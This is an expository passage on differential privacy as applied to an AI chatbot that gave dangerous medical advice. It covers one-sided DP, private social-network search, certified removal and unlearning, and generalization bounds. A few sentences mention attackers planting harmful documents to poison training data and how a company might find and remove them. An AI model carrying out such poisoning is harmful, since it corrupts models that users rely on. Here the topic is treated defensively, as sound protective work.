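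Giving records different levels of protection can itself reveal private information. Suppose the company gives incident reports an ε of 10 and all other conversations an ε of 1. Anyone who learns that a user's record had the higher ε also learns that the user reported an incident. If the company raises ε for everyone who takes the heart medicine, a user's higher ε reveals their illness. *One-sided Differential Privacy* (Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues, 2017) criticises earlier work on personal privacy levels for ignoring such correlations between a record's contents and its level of protection.

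The reweighting by Kulynych and colleagues avoids this problem by giving every record the same guarantee, whatever its group. But it requires each group's size, which is also private information. The company could use a noisy estimate of the size. For a group of three at ε = 1, the typical error would be about 1.4, enough to nearly double the group's weight.

### Protecting only some records

Doudalis and colleagues propose a more radical change. In one-sided DP, a policy marks every record as sensitive or non-sensitive, and the guarantee covers only the sensitive ones. Let D be a dataset and let D′ be the same dataset with one sensitive record replaced by any other record. The algorithm must satisfy

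P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · P[A(D′) ∈ S].

Ordinary DP also requires the inequality to hold with D and D′ swapped. Here, it need not hold in that direction if the replacement is non-sensitive, so the algorithm can publish some non-sensitive records unchanged.

Publishing every non-sensitive record would reveal which records are sensitive. Doudalis and colleagues give the example of a building that tracks its occupants and treats only the smokers' lounge as sensitive. If the system reveals Bob's location everywhere else, an observer who gets no answer can infer that he is in the lounge, which they call an exclusion attack. To prevent this, their algorithm never publishes a sensitive record and publishes each non-sensitive one with probability 1 − exp(−ε). A missing record could then be of either kind, though its absence still raises the odds that it is sensitive by a factor of exp(ε). At ε = 1,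 an observer who thought there was a 10 percent chance that Bob was in the lounge would raise that to 23 percent if his record were missing.

The company could treat a report as non-sensitive if its author agrees to its use in training. With three such reports and ε = 1, each would have a 63 percent chance of being selected, and the chance that at least one is selected would be 95 percent. Training on the selected reports would need no clipping or noise, because it is post-processing of the selection. For a handful of reports, this method preserves far more of the information in them than DP-SGD does.

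The guarantee depends on an attacker not knowing of any correlations between one person's record and the others. It also covers fewer records when releases with different policies are combined. If one release protects health records and another protects children's records, together they guarantee protection only for children's health records.

### Searching for some people while protecting the rest

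Consent works for patients who want to help, but not for attackers who plant harmful data. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) considers investigators who search a social network for "targeted" people, such as terrorists or people infected during an epidemic. The investigators can see who is in contact with whom, but they need a resource-intensive investigation to tell whether someone is a target. The privacy guarantee covers the contacts of everyone who is not a target. The work appeared in a journal as *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (2016).

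Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private* gives the example of a patient with a rare, stigmatised disease who has consulted both a specialist uncle and a small-town doctor. If the police arrest both men for fraud related to that disease, neighbours may work out that the patient connects them, and so learn that the patient has the disease.

The search by Kearns and colleagues has three steps.

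1. Start with a known target and investigate that person's contacts. Do the same for every new target until there are no contacts left to check.
2. Score everyone else by how many contacts they share with the known targets, add Laplace noise to each score, and investigate people in order of their noisy scores until another target turns up.
3. Return to step 1 with the new target.

Only step 2 needs noise, because the targets found in step 1 depend only on links between targets, which the guarantee does not protect. Finding k separate clusters of targets therefore uses (k − 1)ε of the privacy budget, however many people the investigators check.

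Kearns and colleagues tested the search with simulated targets in a network of 235,710 film actors, who were linked if they had appeared in the same film. The paper uses an ε of 0.05 for each new cluster, so once a search has found 14 clusters, one protected person's contacts could double the probability of any outcome. The private search found almost as many targets as an ordinary search when most of them belonged to one large cluster, but both searches found few when the targets formed many small clusters.

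An AI company could use a similar search to find linked accounts that plant harmful documents and exclude their data from training. The search would be much less useful for finding other patients who received the dangerous advice, because they probably have no contact with one another.

The main objection is that someone must decide who loses protection. Kearns and colleagues assume that people have already been divided into targeted and protected groups, and they offer no guarantee about what the search reveals about which group a person is in. Targets need not have done anything wrong, as the epidemic example shows. A company looking for poisoned data would also find honest users who had repeated bad advice, and would have to decide whether they count as targets.

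The guarantee also does not cover the harm that an investigation can do. Kearns and colleagues point out that investigating the entire population would satisfy their definition perfectly, with ε = 0, because investigators would not need to use anyone's contacts. They reject this as too expensive and perhaps indefensible. Agencies already trace contacts without any protection for bystanders, so the method makes an authorised search less harmful to bystanders. It does not help agencies decide whether to authorise the search.

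### Removing the data behind the failure

If attribution points to a set of forum posts, the company may want to delete them and remove their effect from the chatbot, which researchers call unlearning. Certified removal is a mathematical guarantee that this has worked for a record x. Let U be the procedure that updates the trained model after x is deleted. For every set of models S, it must satisfy

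P[U(A(D)) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · P[A(D without x) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. The updated model is then nearly indistinguishable from one that never saw x.

A private model satisfies this condition for any single record even if U does nothing, since the inequality is then just the definition of DP. Under a user-level guarantee, the same applies to everything one person wrote. As Ganesh and colleagues put it, training would give roughly the same result without any of Alice's emails. This is convenient when a user asks the company to delete their data. It also means that deleting one bad post is unlikely to correct the chatbot, because a private model should hardly depend on that post.

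A group of 300 posts can have a much larger effect, because the group privacy bound is too weak to be useful for that many records. The company can't remove this effect by subtracting the posts' gradients from the finished model, because those gradients changed the parameters used to compute later gradients, including those of other records. Approximate methods, such as training the model to make the bad answer less likely, may change that answer but don't show that the posts' other effects are gone.

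Restarting from a saved version of the model would not help much either. In VaultGemma's training, each sequence entered about four of the 100,000 batches. Three hundred harmful sequences would have entered batches about 1,200 times in total, and the first would typically have appeared within the first 100 steps, so the developer would have to repeat nearly the whole run. Removing the sequences' influence takes less computation if the developer splits the data among separate models from the start, as in PATE, and retrains only the models that were trained on those sequences.

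Retraining also weakens the privacy guarantee for the remaining records, because they have now been used to train two models, and in the simplest bound the two models' ε values add up. Fine-tuning on examples written from public information adds nothing to ε. It is also the better choice when no record caused the failure, because deleting records can't supply a warning that was never in the data.

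### Does a fix on the training data carry over?

A model trained without a privacy guarantee can answer its training examples correctly and still fail on similar new ones, because it has memorized the answers. Kulynych and colleagues found this with photographs of blond men in CelebA. Without privacy, accuracy was far higher on the training photographs than on new ones, and sampling blond men more often during training made little difference to accuracy on new photographs. With DP-SGD, accuracy was similar on training and new photographs, and sampling blond men more often improved both.

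They prove that privacy limits this difference for any behaviour that can be scored from 0 to 1, such as whether an answer is dangerous. If a guarantee covers replacing one record with another, the average score on training examples and the average score on new examples from the same source differ by at most

(exp(ε) − 1 + 2δ) / (exp(ε) + 1).

| ε | Largest possible difference, ignoring δ |
|---|---|
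| 0.1 | 5 percentage points |
| 1 | 46 percentage points |
| 2 | 76 percentage points |
| 8 | 99.9 percentage points |

At the values of ε common in deep learning, the theorem therefore promises little, and the evidence comes mainly from the experiments.

The basic theorem guarantees even less about rare behaviour. If three records in a million concern the heart medicine, the chatbot could get all of them right and every new question about the medicine wrong, and the average error rate over all records would change by only three in a million. Kulynych and colleagues therefore prove a version for subgroups, with the same limit for every group that has at least one member in the training data. At ε = 0.1, the error rates on training questions and new questions about the medicine could differ by at most 5 percentage points.

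But this limit applies to an average over many possible datasets and training runs, and the company has only one of each. Kulynych and colleagues construct a learner whose training and test results match exactly on average, although its classifiers are never better than guessing on new cases. Half the time the classifier gets every training example right, and the other half it gets every one wrong. Kulynych and colleagues also prove a stronger result that rules out such a learner, but it applies to the dataset as a whole and needs many examples. With a stability limit of 5 percentage points, it requires at least 800 examples and allows an expected difference of up to 20 points between training and test results.

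Similar results on old and new questions can also mean that the model fails both. Sanyal and colleagues proved that accurate private models must fail some very small groups. Kulynych and colleagues reply that this lower bound on error disappears for groups of more than 100, even at ε = 0.1, and that all the groups in their experiments were larger than that. Their reply doesn't cover a group as small as the three patients.

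The company can still learn something by asking its retrained private model the three patients' original questions. If the model recommends the remedy again, it will probably do the same for new patients. Three correct answers are much weaker evidence that the problem is fixed, since a model that is right only 37 percent of the time would give three in a row about one time in 20. The company would learn far more by testing the model on several hundred new questions about the medicine, written from public information and including unusual wordings.
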